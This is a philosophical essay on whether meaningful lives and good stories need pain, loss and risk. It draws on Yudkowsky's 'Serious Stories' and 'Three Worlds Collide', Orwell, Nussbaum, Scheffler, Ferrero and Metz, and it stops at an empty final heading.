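# Whether meaningful lives and serious stories require real pain, loss and risk

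## The argument that a good world needs some pain

Whether a good life needs some pain is an old question in religion and philosophy. Religious thinkers who tried to explain why a good God permits evil, a project called theodicy, often answered that hardship makes some goods possible. The modern form of the question is whether people would lose something worth keeping if medicine, genetic engineering or a very capable AI could take grief, failure and danger out of human life. Some writers think they would. Others think this belief is only a way of making peace with suffering that nobody has yet been able to prevent.

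Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* (January 2009), one of a series of blog posts on what kind of future people should want, contains a compact version of the case for keeping some pain. It has three steps:

1. If nothing in a world ever goes wrong, or if nobody there ever feels pain or sorrow, that world contains no stories worth reading.
2. Nobody would want to live in a world that they would not want to read about.
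3. Therefore "into each eudaimonic life a little pain must fall", where "eudaimonic" (from Aristotle's word) means flourishing.

Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about artificial intelligence, came to this argument while thinking about safe AI, which he had once pictured as a genie that grants wishes. People would wish away every problem, leaving no stories to tell, and he thought this would be a problem only for novelists. Later he wondered whether being unable to think of a story set in such a world meant he would not want to live there. He states the argument in order to test it, and does so reluctantly because it reminds him of theodicy. He especially doubts that what we want to read shows how we want to live ("You simply don't optimize a story the way you optimize a real life"), and he ends his discussion with "I don't know".

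Even if both premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion about each life, because they are only about worlds. One unhappy person would give a world its stories, even if everyone else lived unharmed. The first premise also combines two conditions, things going wrong and people hurting, and it is far from obvious that a story needs both.

### Orwell and the writing manuals

The post borrows part of its case from George Orwell. Orwell (1943), writing as "John Freeman" in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, asked why nobody can describe a happy society that a reader would want to join. The Orwell Foundation lists the essay under its usual title, "Can Socialists be Happy?", but Yudkowsky cites it as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". Orwell's one example of a successful description of happiness is the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who are in high spirits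 because for once they have enough to eat. He contrasts them with the perfect societies of H. G. Wells and William Morris, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels* and the Christian Heaven, all of which he finds dreary. He concludes that people cannot describe happiness, "nor perhaps" imagine it, "except in terms of contrast". He thinks this also explains why pictures of paradise change from age to age. Overworked people imagined endless rest, and medieval songs praised the spring because it ended months of salt pork in smoky huts.

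Orwell's views give little support for keeping pain, though. He wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable, and he wrote, in the middle of a war, that to make such slaughter impossible "is a good objective". But he declined to describe perfection in detail. His claim is mostly about what writers can put on the page, and Yudkowsky extends it to what people could feel when he presents the essay as an account of why utopia fails in reality as well as in literature. The relief Orwell has in mind is also "either from effort or pain", so by his own account effort might be enough.

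The argument's other source is advice to novelists. Yudkowsky quotes the science-fiction writer Orson Scott Card ("Stories are about people's pain") and Jack Bickham, who taught that every scene must end in disaster. The publisher of Bickham's *Scene and Structure* still advertises that rule, and writing teachers still give similar advice. *Are You Being Too Nice to Your Characters* (Craven, 2025) warns suspense writers that "if your characters aren't suffering, your story probably is".

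But the manuals do not all ask for the same thing. Dacus (2008) explains in *Hooking the Reader* that Bickham builds a scene from a character's goal, a conflict over it, and the character's failure to reach it, which he calls the "disaster". In her example, the goal is for Anne to show George some possible sites, and that could go wrong without anyone being hurt. The screenwriting teacher Syd Field, quoted in the Narrative Transformation Lab's *Conflict*, asks only for a character with a need and some obstacles. The novelist Mindy Mejia, by contrast, writes in *Mindy Mejia on Pain* that conflict is simply another name writers have for pain. The three-step argument depends on something like that equation, which is wrong because people enjoy some obstacles and have headaches that are not part of any conflict.

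### What the word "pain" covers

A climber on a winter face is frightened, and her fingers ache with cold. She may not reach the top, and she may die. Her situation includes at least seven different things that people ordinarily group together as the "pain" or "hardship" of climbing.

A climber's aching legs and her fear are both *pain*, if that word covers any unpleasant sensation or feeling, bodily or emotional, of any strength. Pain becomes *suffering* when she minds it and wants it to end, which she may not if the view is good. Massin goes further in *Suffering Pains* and denies that either is a kind of the other. *Agony* is suffering so strong or so long that it overwhelms or damages the person, as a night in the open with frostbite might. *Loss* is the end or destruction of something she values. It need not hurt, as when a falling rock kills her instantly and she loses everything without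 feeling pain. *Risk* is the chance of such a loss. *Failure* is not reaching the summit, and *striving* is sustained effort towards a summit she might not reach. The *stakes* are whatever she stands to gain or lose by how the climb turns out.

A climber can strive and fail on an indoor wall with a good rope, at almost no risk to her life. She can also break a leg by slipping on ice in a car park, without having striven for anything. So a reader can agree that a story about a climb needs a summit the climber might miss without agreeing that it needs frostbite. Yudkowsky himself suggests that perhaps a story needs "simply striving", and adds that somebody could test this.

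### Whether suffering has to be felt

Philosophers and doctors have recently argued over whether suffering must be an experience. The answer matters because it determines what would count as "a world without suffering."

Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, holds that suffering must be felt. He defines it as an unpleasant feeling together with a present desire that the feeling not be occurring. His opponents define it by what happens to a person's life. Jennifer Corns equates suffering with a significant disruption of someone's agency, felt or not, and Eleonore Stump writes that a wrongdoer's life suffers from the evil he does even if he feels no pain over it. A climber lying unconscious in a crevasse is suffering on Corns's account but not on Brady's. Tate (2025), in *Objective Suffering*, explains that if suffering is subjective, nobody can correct a person's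 report of it, whereas if it is objective, people can be mistaken about their own suffering, as they can about whether they are ill. Tate tries to join the two sides by tentatively defining suffering as the experience of a gap between how things are and how they ought to be.

If everybody took a drug that removed every unpleasant feeling, suffering in Brady's sense would end, but there would still be avalanches, bereavements and failed expeditions. Ending suffering in Corns's sense would require preventing such events.

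Brady's main argument for his side bears directly on whether a good life needs pain. If suffering just is whatever damages a person's agency or flourishing, then no suffering can itself be part of living well. Yet remorse after doing wrong and grief after a death look like real suffering and also like part of living well, since people would think less of someone who felt neither. So, he concludes, the objective accounts are false. He considers three main replies:

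- Corns allows that suffering can disrupt one part of a person's agency and still be good for her overall, as hunger is for someone who is dangerously obese. Brady answers that the benefit comes from not eating. If a pill could take the hunger away, she ought to take the pill. Remorse is different, he thinks, because there the feeling itself is the right response.
- An opponent could say that what suffering damages is happiness, which pain and remorse do not promote. Brady answers that this is plausible mainly if happiness means pleasant feeling, and an account built on pleasant feeling is hardly an objective one.
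- Tate, in earlier work, denied that the pain children need in order to grow up counts as suffering. Brady answers that the same reasoning would stop grief from being suffering, which is very hard to believe.

Thana de Campos-Rudinsky, replying in the same journal, takes a middle position. She describes suffering as a disruption of flourishing that arises when love or justice is violated or absent, and says it is neither a purely inner experience nor reducible to outward conditions. She accepts that grief and remorse are proper responses that can lead to something good, but she does not accept that any suffering is good in itself.

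The felt sense of "suffering" is more useful for asking whether good lives need it. If suffering means whatever blocks flourishing, then by definition flourishing never needs suffering, but a grieving person still hurts just as much. The objective accounts are right that a life can go badly without the person noticing, and the word "loss" can describe that.

### Three things that "require" can mean

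Someone who says that a good life requires suffering or risk may be making any of three claims, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the other two.

The *constitutive claim* is that suffering or risk is part of what some good is, so the good cannot exist without it. Brady's view of remorse has this form. A man who repays what he stole but feels nothing has done something useful, but he has not felt remorse. One could say the same of the climber's courage and her danger. To refute a constitutive claim, a critic has to give a clear case in which the same good is fully present without the suffering or risk. If the claim is true, no new technology could provide such a case. Arguments of this sort tend to stall over whether the critic's case involves the same good, and a defender can win too easily by including pain in the definition. It is then fair to ask why anyone should prefer the good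 so defined to a similar one without pain.

The *instrumental claim* is that suffering or risk causes a good, which might also come about in another way. Perhaps cold nights have made the climber patient. A critic can show that cold nights do not make people patient, or can find something else that does. Brady's hunger pill tests the claim in the second way. If the pill works, hunger may still produce the good at present, but that is no longer a reason to keep it. The same test applies to part of Brady's own case. He calls bodily pain a virtue because it protects the body better than any feasible alternative, and he cites Paul Brand's failure to build a warning system that worked without unpleasant feeling. A better device would defeat that argument, but not his further point that remorse is the fitting response to wrongdoing.

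Writers often don't say which of these claims they mean. Stump, in *Suffering and Flourishing*, observes that great personal thriving seems to occur "largely if not exclusively" among people who also suffer greatly. Even if she is right about the pattern, suffering might be part of their greatness, a cause of it, or neither. People who attempt large things might simply run into more trouble.

Orwell makes the *contrast claim* that people can feel or recognise good things only by comparison with bad ones. On this view, the climber's soup tastes wonderful because she was cold an hour ago. Yudkowsky asks whether a speck of dust in the eye would feel like torture if someone removed all the worst pains. In decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and adding the same constant to every number doesn't affect choices, because those depend only on the differences between the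 numbers. If feelings worked the same way, making every experience better by an equal amount would leave people feeling just as they did before. Yudkowsky thinks feelings don't work this way, because the brain has separate circuits for reward and punishment. He also points to people with congenital analgesia, who have never felt bodily pain, and says he has never heard of them finding weak pleasures intolerable.

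This is the right kind of evidence, since the contrast claim fails if people can fully enjoy a good without having experienced its opposite. But it is thin, because "I never heard" is an informal remark rather than a survey. People with this condition also still know grief, fear and boredom, so the case counts at most against a version of the claim limited to bodily pain. A simpler objection is that a comparison needs only a difference, and a good day in the mountains can differ from a better one without any pain.

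### A meaningful life and a happy one

The second step of the argument is about a world where people would want to live, and they might judge such a world by whether their lives in it would be happy or by whether they would be meaningful. A happy life feels pleasant, while a *meaningful life* has a point or significance. The climber on her ledge is not happy, but she may still be right that the expedition is among the things that give her life its point. Nelson (2025), in *Suffering and Intellectual (Dis)Ability*, uses "meaning" differently, arguing that an unpleasant experience amounts to suffering only if the person can make meaning of it. His claim is about how someone interprets an experience, so it doesn't establish whether that person's life has a point.

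Orwell relies on the distinction without naming it. He describes Voltaire's royal lovers, who feast, hunt and make love without end, and asks who would not sicken of it after a few weeks. He then says that people who get themselves killed in civil wars or tortured in secret prisons do it for a world in which human beings love one another. He concludes that the real objective of socialism is brotherhood, and that happiness is at best a by-product. If painless utopias repel readers because nobody in them has anything to do that matters, then pain is an odd remedy, since a pain such as a toothache would not give Voltaire's lovers anything to live for.

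There are four competing views on whether a good world needs pain. One is that love, courage and value itself depend on exposure to loss, so a climber who could lose nothing would have nothing to be brave about. Yudkowsky leans, without much confidence, towards what he calls the path of courage, which means removing the pain that destroys people, keeping the rest, and making people stronger. The philosopher David Pearce, whom he quotes, would end all involuntary suffering by changing the biology that produces it, and have higher and lower degrees of well-being serve the purposes that pain serves now. Others think a good life needs only the difficulty that people choose for themselves, as climbers do. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, could end suffering and chose wrongly, it would either leave people in agony for nothing or take from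 them something they had good reason to keep.

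## The view that love, courage and value depend on exposure to loss

If courage is a way of acting in danger, and if loving somebody partly consists in being open to losing them, then a technology that ended all danger and loss would end courage and love too. This is a constitutive claim, about what courage and love are, so improving the technology would not solve the problem. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who took it from Aristotle and the Greek tragedians.

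### Courage, generosity and the Greek gods

Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) examines an ambition she finds in Greek philosophy to make a good life safe from luck. Plato took it furthest. In his *Symposium*, Socrates describes a lover who learns to look past any particular person and contemplate beauty itself, which can't fall ill or leave. Socrates has already achieved some of this detachment, since cold, tiredness and sexual temptation don't affect him. Bernard Knox, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books (1986), found this "not an inviting prospect".

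Nussbaum sides with Aristotle, who on her reading accepted that catastrophe can ruin a good life and saw that some of the best things in such a life could not exist if nothing could ever go wrong. She argues this one virtue at a time. "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage", she writes in a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*. Her later book *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) adds more cases, which Fischer (1999) sets out in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* before criticising them. Moderation is how a creature that excess can make ill manages its appetite. Justice and generosity involve sharing things like food, which people need in order to live, so a god who needs no food would have no opportunity to be generous.

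She makes a similar argument about personal ties. If children did not need parents to survive, and citizens did not need their city, human relationships would become optional and playful, as they are among Homer's gods. She also thinks a completely safe love lacks a beauty that people find in the willingness to love someone who may change or die.

Nussbaum's argument is about what courage is, not about whether danger makes people brave or comfort makes them soft. A bodyguard who steps in front of a gun he knows is loaded with blanks has not acted bravely, whatever effect his training has had on his character. Whether hardship builds character is a question for psychologists, and her argument would still hold if the answer were no.

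Homer's gods are an awkward example, though. In the *Iliad* a mortal soldier wounds both Aphrodite and Ares, and the sea goddess Thetis grieves for her son Achilles while he is still alive. These gods can't die, but they can be hurt and can lose people they love. So they show at most a life without death, which may be quite different from a life without harm.

### Odysseus and Calypso

In Book 5 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso has kept Odysseus on her island for seven years. She wants him as her husband and offers him eternal life. Burton's *Odysseus, Calypso, and the Philosophy of Immortality* stresses that she offers eternal youth as well. She warns him that if he knew how much trouble lay between him and his home, he would stay. Odysseus admits that a goddess surpasses his wife Penelope, who is mortal and will age. He wants to go home anyway, and if some god wrecks him at sea, he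 will endure that too. He knows what he is choosing, because he has already visited the underworld, where the dead Achilles told him that he would rather be a poor man's hired labourer than king of all the dead.

Nussbaum (1990) discusses Odysseus's choice to leave Calypso in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge*. The example suits her case because Odysseus seems to prefer a life with ageing, shipwreck and death to one without them, and most readers want him to. If readers are right to want this, mortal life has something that Calypso can't supply.

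But if Odysseus accepted the offer, he would never again see Penelope, his son or Ithaca, and he spends his days on the shore weeping for them. *Political Theory on Death and Dying* notes that the strength of his love for what is his own appears to drive the choice. On that reading, he accepts death so that he can go home, not because mortality attracts him. A fairer test would be to offer him immortality on Ithaca, with Penelope and Telemachus immortal too. Homer never includes that offer, but it is hard to believe that the Odysseus of Book 5 would have refused it so that Penelope could grow old. In a later Greek epic, the lost *Telegony*, the goddess Circe did make Penelope and Telemachus immortal, though only after Odysseus was dead.

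Calypso's island isn't free of loss either. If Odysseus stayed, he would miss his family for ever, which is worse than missing them for twenty years. Calypso, who can't die, loses him when he sails and complains bitterly about it to Hermes, the messenger god. The episode is good evidence that people will accept danger for the sake of particular people and places, but much weaker evidence about whether they need the danger.

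Nussbaum thinks people may still try to improve human life. Lele (2012), in *Of transcendence*, describes the kind of transcendence Nussbaum endorses as surpassing one's own limits, and contrasts it with an ascent beyond the physical world. On Nussbaum's view, Odysseus can sensibly try to become wiser, healthier and kinder on Ithaca, but he can't sensibly want to become a creature that has no use for wisdom or kindness. This allows a great deal of improvement, because a doctor who cures one disease after another is only improving a human life, and it is unclear which cure would go too far.

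### Scheffler's argument

Samuel Scheffler makes a larger claim. Where Nussbaum argues that particular virtues need danger, he argues that valuing anything at all depends on a life that ends. He does so in *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, a chapter of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where he also maintains that it is reasonable to be afraid of death. He doesn't set the argument out formally. The philosopher John Danaher has reconstructed it for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), and with some passages of Scheffler's own added it goes roughly like this:

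1. A human life has stages, and what counts as an achievement depends on the stage. Learning to read is an achievement for a child and not for most adults. These stages belong to a life with a beginning and an end.
2. Ideas such as loss, illness, injury, risk and danger get much of their content from the knowledge that a person can die at any moment and certainly will die. Without those ideas it is unclear what health, safety, gain and benefit would mean.
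3. People make every decision with limited time. The limit forces them to settle what is worth doing and caring about, and without it they might not be guided by ideas of value at all.
4. A life that could not end would have none of these features.
5. So it is doubtful that such a life would be a recognisably human one, or that its owner would value anything. In Scheffler's words, "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all".

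The argument conflates death with danger, and the second premise does so within a single sentence. Being certain to die eventually, being liable to die at any moment, and being liable to get hurt are three separate conditions, and a world could have any of them without the others. In a city where nothing could injure anyone and everyone died painlessly in their sleep on their ninetieth birthday, people would still have stages of life and limited time, so the first and third premises give no reason to think that they would value nothing. Only the part of the second premise that concerns danger counts against the city. People who never aged but could fall off cliffs would face plenty of danger but have no fixed limit on their lives.

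Most of Scheffler's argument therefore doesn't bear on whether a good world needs pain, loss and risk. Anyone who argues that it does has to rely on the second premise, which is weaker than it looks. People who had never met illness may well have little use for the word "health", but they would still be healthy. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people until vaccination ended it in the 1970s. Most people now alive have never thought of themselves as free from smallpox, because they have nothing to contrast that freedom with, but they still benefit from it.

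The third premise has a similar gap. A reader with one free afternoon and two good novels has to decide which matters more to her. The shortage of time explains why she has to decide, but not why either novel is good.

Scheffler's book also contains an argument that counts against this view. Srinivasan's *After the Meteor Strike* describes Scheffler's best-known thought experiment, in which people learn that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after they have died of natural causes. Scheffler predicts that their projects would stop mattering to them and that joy would become hard to find. If he is right, people can value what they do only while they are fairly confident that humanity will last, so value here depends on something being safe. Scheffler connects his two arguments by saying that people's confidence in their values requires that they die and that others live, but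 nothing in the meteor argument suggests that putting those others in danger would help.

### Immortality with and without danger

Danaher points out that Scheffler's target is a life that can't end, even if the person living it wants it to. Few people who want longer lives are asking for that, although some religious believers may be. They mostly want either a body that doesn't decay but that an accident or an attacker can still destroy, or a body that only their own decision can destroy. Scheffler's argument hardly applies to the first, because danger remains. It is stronger against the second, and Danaher accepts that illness, harm and safety would mean something very different there. He is largely persuaded by the premises about danger and limited time, but less so by the one about stages, since an endless life might still divide into finite stages.

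If people stopped ageing but could still die in accidents, they would have more to lose. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, observes that someone who might live forever has much more to lose by dying than someone with forty years left. An unageing climber on a loose rock face would be risking thousands of years of life, so if courage depends on exposure to loss, as the constitutive view holds, hers should count for more.

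Fischer makes a simpler reply to Nussbaum. People who could never die might still face horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love, and facing these well would take something very like courage. Their marriages could fail, and the unhappiness could last much longer than it does for mortals. They would still have ambitions, too. Fischer imagines an immortal philosopher humiliated at a conference because in all that time she has published only one paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Ferrero records that Nussbaum later recanted the claim that human values depend on mortality.

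Fischer's examples show that courage doesn't need death, but they don't help someone who wants to abolish harm as well. His immortals are brave because they can still be tortured and abandoned, so his argument relies on the rest of what Nussbaum said.

Ferrero asks what the argument requires. He first sets aside pain, disappointment, and loss of standing, as when a friend betrays or neglects someone, because an immortal could suffer these too. He then argues that choice and value depend on *structural scarcity* of opportunities, which means that taking one opportunity puts another permanently out of reach and nothing later will replace it.

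A choice can matter even when nobody is in danger and nobody has to die. For example, a father who can live forever might be offered a year's work abroad when his daughter is five. He will have endless other years, and perhaps other daughters, but this girl will not be five again. He can choose badly, and he can't get back what he gives up.

The opposite condition, structural abundance, holds when options are interchangeable or always recur, when mistakes and delays lead to no loss, and when there is time to try everything. Ferrero agrees that life under abundance would be shapeless, with no urgency and nothing to regret. But a mortal could live like that too, if death came only after she had done everything there was to do. So a limit on life is neither sufficient nor necessary to make choices matter.

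One objection is that every chance returns in infinite time. Jorge Luis Borges wrote that his immortals knew this, and several philosophers assume it. Ferrero replies that infinite time doesn't guarantee it. Events might repeat in a cycle, or they might keep changing, so that missed chances never return. He calls this a conjecture and claims only that such a life is conceivable. It might still be dreadful, and he leaves open whether someone who lived forever would eventually run out of good things to do.

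His reply seems right about what choice requires. It keeps the constitutive view's idea that a life needs something at stake, but it greatly reduces how bad the loss must be. The father loses a year with his daughter or a year of work he would have loved, and either way he ends up with something good. The example doesn't require illness or violence. It may still involve a little unpleasant feeling, because Ferrero thinks regret is the fitting response to a lost opportunity, much as Brady thought remorse was fitting after a wrong.

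### Whether people who cannot be hurt would lack anything

If nothing could injure people, make them ill or frighten them, they would by definition have no courage of the kind Nussbaum describes, even if they still had to choose between opportunities. But showing that a good cannot exist without danger does not show that people would be worse off without danger. A defender of danger also needs to show that nothing as good would replace the lost good.

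Danaher doubts that anyone can be sure of this. He thinks that pleasure and theoretical knowledge don't depend on threats to life, and that people might acquire new values that make up for the old ones. He compares the change to a bet in which people risk a familiar set of values for an unfamiliar one. That is a reason for caution, but the same reason would apply if people now lived without danger and somebody proposed to introduce it.

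Thaddeus Metz's chapter in Cholbi and Timmerman's *Exploring the Philosophy of Death and Dying* gives some idea of what could still make life meaningful without exposure to loss. His own argument is that death does not take the meaning out of life, and he doesn't say that a life without death would be meaningful. But his examples of meaningful lives are useful here. They include Mother Teresa and Nelson Mandela, whose work depended on poverty and injustice, and Albert Einstein, Charles Darwin, John Coltrane and Pablo Picasso, who devoted themselves to finding things out or making things. These four men had their troubles, but people who couldn't be hurt could still pursue physics and music. Metz also thinks people usually have good reason to put off death far beyond eighty, so that they can learn more, create better art and deepen their relationships. Scheffler could agree, since a longer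 life still ends, but this suggests that the value of these activities doesn't depend on their ending soon.

Love is a harder case. Some philosophers whom Metz reports argue that helping people makes most sense if their lives are fragile and nobody will compensate them for what they suffer. If no one can perish, there is no point in trying to save anyone. A mother whose child can't fall ill will never nurse him through the night, and she may feel that she has missed a way of loving him. But besides rescuing and nursing one another, people also teach, cook, play music and keep each other company. Adult children who no longer need their parents for food or shelter still visit them, and parents don't generally think less of a visit because it was optional. Nussbaum is probably right that relationships among people without needs would be more optional and more playful, but she gives less reason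 to think that they would be shallow.

Nussbaum suggests that a friendship lacks depth if one friend could never sacrifice herself for the other. An anonymous blogger answers this in *Nussbaum: Immortal Mortals* (2009) with the case of a woman who would give up anything for her friend, including her life, but never has to. Her love seems no less valuable, so her willingness matters rather than an actual death. Nussbaum might reply, correctly, that a person who can't die can't be willing to die. But an immortal living under Ferrero's scarcity still has things to give up, such as the year when her daughter is five, and the blogger notes that people already show love by giving up their time.

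The constitutive view is correct that people who could not be hurt would lack some real goods, above all courage. They would keep or adapt most of the others. But the view provides no way to weigh the missing goods against the harm that danger causes.

### What the view gives no reason to keep

Even where the view is right, it requires only that loss be possible. A climber who trusts her life to a sound rope is exposed to loss if the rope could break, and she is no braver because her friends' ropes did break. Among enough climbers, even a small risk will produce some deaths, but a world with one climbing death in a century would satisfy Nussbaum's definition of courage as well as a world with thousands a year. The definition also doesn't require that an injured climber lie in agony for a week before she dies.

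Nussbaum herself gives the best evidence that actual losses can be too great. She ends *The Fragility of Goodness* with Euripides' *Hecuba*, a play about the captured queen of Troy. In Knox's summary, the Greeks sacrifice Hecuba's daughter Polyxena, who dies with such dignity that her mother reflects that a noble person stays noble whatever happens. Then Hecuba finds the body of her son, murdered by the friend she had trusted to look after him. She lures this man and his small sons into a tent, where she and the other women kill the children and put out his eyes. Hecuba had a settled good character, and her losses destroyed it along with her ability to trust anyone. Nussbaum says Polyxena was lucky to die before life could do the same to her. If exposure to loss matters because it makes love and trust possible, then anyone who accepts Nussbaum's view has a reason to prevent losses that leave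 people unable to love or trust.

A further objection applies to virtues that exist to put something right. Metz asks his readers to imagine a younger sister who is about to touch a hot stove. Pulling her away is worth doing because burns are bad, and no decent person would heat the stove to have the chance. Similarly, a generous man wants the hungry to eat, and he would be glad if nobody were hungry again. If he kept some of them hungry so that he could go on feeding them, he would no longer be generous. Such a virtue can't be a reason for keeping the evil it responds to, because having the virtue involves wanting that evil gone.

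Metz says that certain injustices give some people a major opportunity for meaning, and Mandela's struggle against apartheid gave his life a great deal of it. It would be odd to treat that as a reason to keep apartheid, because Mandela would then have spent some fifty years working toward something that was in one respect a misfortune.

A defender of the constitutive view can answer that this argument considers only the viewpoint of someone who has the virtue. Somebody designing a whole world might still think it better with some hunger and some generosity than with neither, as theodicists suppose God did. But then the hungry suffer for a good that mostly belongs to other people. The designer would have to justify that to them, and saying that others were generous to them doesn't seem enough if they could have had food all along.

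The objection doesn't apply to every good on Nussbaum's list. A climber's courage doesn't repair anything, and she doesn't want the mountain removed. Unlike the hungry, she chose her danger. Love doesn't exist to repair anything either, and Calypso's complaint shows why it may be the strongest case for the constitutive view. She loses Odysseus because he wants to be somewhere else, and no cure for disease or death would have prevented that. To be certain of keeping him, she would have had to control what he wanted. Someone who loves a free person can therefore be left, even in a world where nobody can be injured. This exposure to loss does seem to be part of love, and people could keep it while getting rid of smallpox, famine and war.

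## The view that bearable pain should stay and crushing pain should go

Someone can accept that love includes the risk of being left and still want to end most of the world's suffering. Yudkowsky leans towards this view in *Serious Stories*, where he describes a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". He would get rid of torture, starvation, AIDS and child sexual abuse, and also the weariness and petty trouble that grind some people down until they think about suicide. He would keep the pain that stops people from putting a finger in the fire, the guilt of having put a friend's finger there, and the pain of breaking up with a lover.

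He would also make minds harder to damage. He suspects that a broken leg seems frightening partly because ordinary life already exhausts people, and that the remaining pain might not scare them much if they had more strength in reserve.

### Why stop short of ending all pain

Yudkowsky thinks the world probably contains too much pain. He argues that no god designed the world, so it would be a strange coincidence if the amount were exactly right, and he thinks it unlikely that there is too little. He also guesses that an urge to avoid injury could protect people as pain does, but without hurting, and that Pearce is very probably right that technology could abolish suffering. So he has to explain why people should keep some pain even if they could do without it.

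His main reason is caution. He sees human nature as a balance of conflicting parts, and he doesn't know how many large parts anyone could delete before it collapsed into something much simpler, such as a creature that only maximises its expected pleasure. This caution is sensible, since nobody fully understands human nature, but it applies equally to his own proposal to strengthen minds. A person whom no grief could damage might be stranger to us than one who felt less grief. Caution is also mainly a reason to make changes slowly and reversibly, rather than to stop at a particular point.

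He also likes the idea that people in such a world could read our stories, and that we could write stories about them. This has some value, because people who couldn't make sense of *Romeo and Juliet* would have lost touch with us. But readers today follow the *Iliad* without having fought with spears, so people who had known grief but never agony could probably follow most of our books too. Being able to understand old books is also a small benefit compared with the pain of a broken leg.

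Yudkowsky raises the best objection himself. He hasn't lived both with and without pain, and he may prefer to keep bearable pain simply because he is afraid of a world as different as "Analgesia", his name for the painless one. "The path of courage" would then be an ironic name for his choice. Or he may prefer it because it is the smaller change and he has trouble empathising across a larger gap.

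His next post, *Eutopia is Scary* (January 2009), gives a reason to take this worry seriously. Yudkowsky thinks that if someone brought Benjamin Franklin to the present, Franklin would probably agree that life had improved but would also be disgusted and frightened. A good future should disturb us in the same way, because it is better. Yudkowsky tested this by inventing a fictional world and adding every arguably good idea that offended him. For instance, he got rid of science textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, as it is rude to give away the ending of a film. To his surprise, he came to like this world more than any of his serious proposals. He warns that an idea isn't right just because it shocks people, and that most possible changes would make things worse. Still, if he is right about Franklin, feeling uneasy about a painless world is poor evidence against it.

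Yudkowsky also writes that he began to wonder whether his older, safer visions of the future were good news mainly to people who live in constant danger of death or permanent damage. The abolitionists' wish to end all pain could have the same origin. Someone who has just spent the night with a kidney stone is badly placed to judge whether people should keep mild regret. Fear of the unfamiliar might explain why some people want to keep mild pain, and fear of pain might explain why others want to abolish it, so neither preference is strong evidence by itself.

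### What the Superhappies offer

Yudkowsky raised these questions in his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote partly to illustrate points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Its humans, living centuries from now, have cured ageing and largely ended war and hunger. They still allow bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, so they have more or less taken the path of courage.

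A human ship meets two alien species on the same expedition. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children after the children are old enough to think, talk and beg for their lives. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced than the humans or the Babyeaters, have eliminated bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. They feel other creatures' suffering as their own and propose to remove the same three things from humanity.

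The Superhappies also try to be fair. In exchange, they will learn to make art that humans like, acquire a sense of humour, and take their pleasures in more complicated ways, provided that their total pleasure doesn't fall much. The Babyeaters must change so that their children become conscious only after the age at which adults eat them. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies will have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious.

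Akon, who commands the human ship, objects that the Superhappies themselves accept some pain, since they suffer when others suffer and would presumably think less of themselves if they didn't. Their spokeswoman answers that he has misread them. They evolved a general ability to feel what others feel, and they never bothered to exclude pain from it because they didn't expect to meet space travellers who still had any. If they met a species they couldn't repair, they would replace their shared pain with a plain urge to help. Akon then objects that humans have chosen to keep pain. She replies that this matters less to her species than to his, and that human children haven't chosen it.

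Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, Akon accepts, and many people kill themselves and their children before the aliens arrive to change them. In the other, the "True Ending", the crew blows up the star of an inhabited system to cut the aliens off from Earth. There is time to evacuate fewer than a tenth of the system's children. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

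The story is a flawed test of whether people should keep pain, because the offer includes too much else. A reader can reject it because the aliens would impose it by force, or because it involves eating infants, and still want to get rid of toothache. Readers have also disagreed with the title of the second ending. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the ending in which humans accept is better. This is a fan wiki's impression and nobody counted, but the wiki's explanation is good. People usually picture a life of pure pleasure as a rat pressing a lever until it dies. The Superhappies have friends, make things and explore space, so the usual reasons for finding such a life pathetic don't apply to them.

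Yudkowsky fears that minds without pain would collapse into something simple, yet he imagined the Superhappies, painless minds that hadn't, although an invented species can't show that such minds are possible. In the novella, the Superhappies have no fiction because they never communicate anything they disbelieve. That reason is unrelated to pain, so their lack of fiction doesn't confirm his worry about who could read our stories.

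### What children's pain does to the objection

The spokeswoman's remark about children is the most important argument in the story. She says that when human children are hurt, "they do not contemplate its meaning, they only call for it to stop". Akon has no answer. He later thinks of a ten-year-old screaming with a broken finger while the doctors only partly numb it, and he can't explain why humans do this.

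The humans find the argument hard to resist because they have just used it themselves. The adult Babyeaters endorse eating children. They refused to alter themselves to have only one child each, because they regard the killing as the central truth of life. Their novelists write wise aliens who explain that no species could become intelligent or cooperative without it. The human crew dismiss this endorsement because the children run away. If adult endorsement doesn't justify what happens to Babyeater children, then human adults can't justify a child's broken finger just by endorsing it.

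A parent could reply that children object to many things that are good for them, such as vaccinations. Parents are right to vaccinate a screaming toddler, but they do it for the immunity, and they would choose a painless vaccine if it worked as well. To answer the Superhappies, they would have to show that the pain itself does the child some good.

They might say that she will be glad of it when she grows up, as people sometimes say about hard childhoods. Such testimony needs care, as the Babyeaters show, because every adult Babyeater is a survivor whose society taught it to approve of eating children. Their case is worse, since the eaten children never live to form an opinion about what happened to them, as human children usually do. Even so, adults' approval of the pain they grew up with is weak evidence that they needed it.

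One reader who commented on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* proposed a compromise in which pain would be off by default but people could switch it on. No child would then suffer for a philosophy she had never heard of, and adults who thought pain important could still have it. Another reader would accept the aliens' offer only if losing pain did not disrupt the rest of human development. That condition matters for children, who learn about fire and knives partly by getting hurt. Yudkowsky notes that people born unable to feel pain have to keep checking themselves for cuts and burns. Children with pain switched off would therefore need some other warning of injury.

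### Three rules for drawing the line

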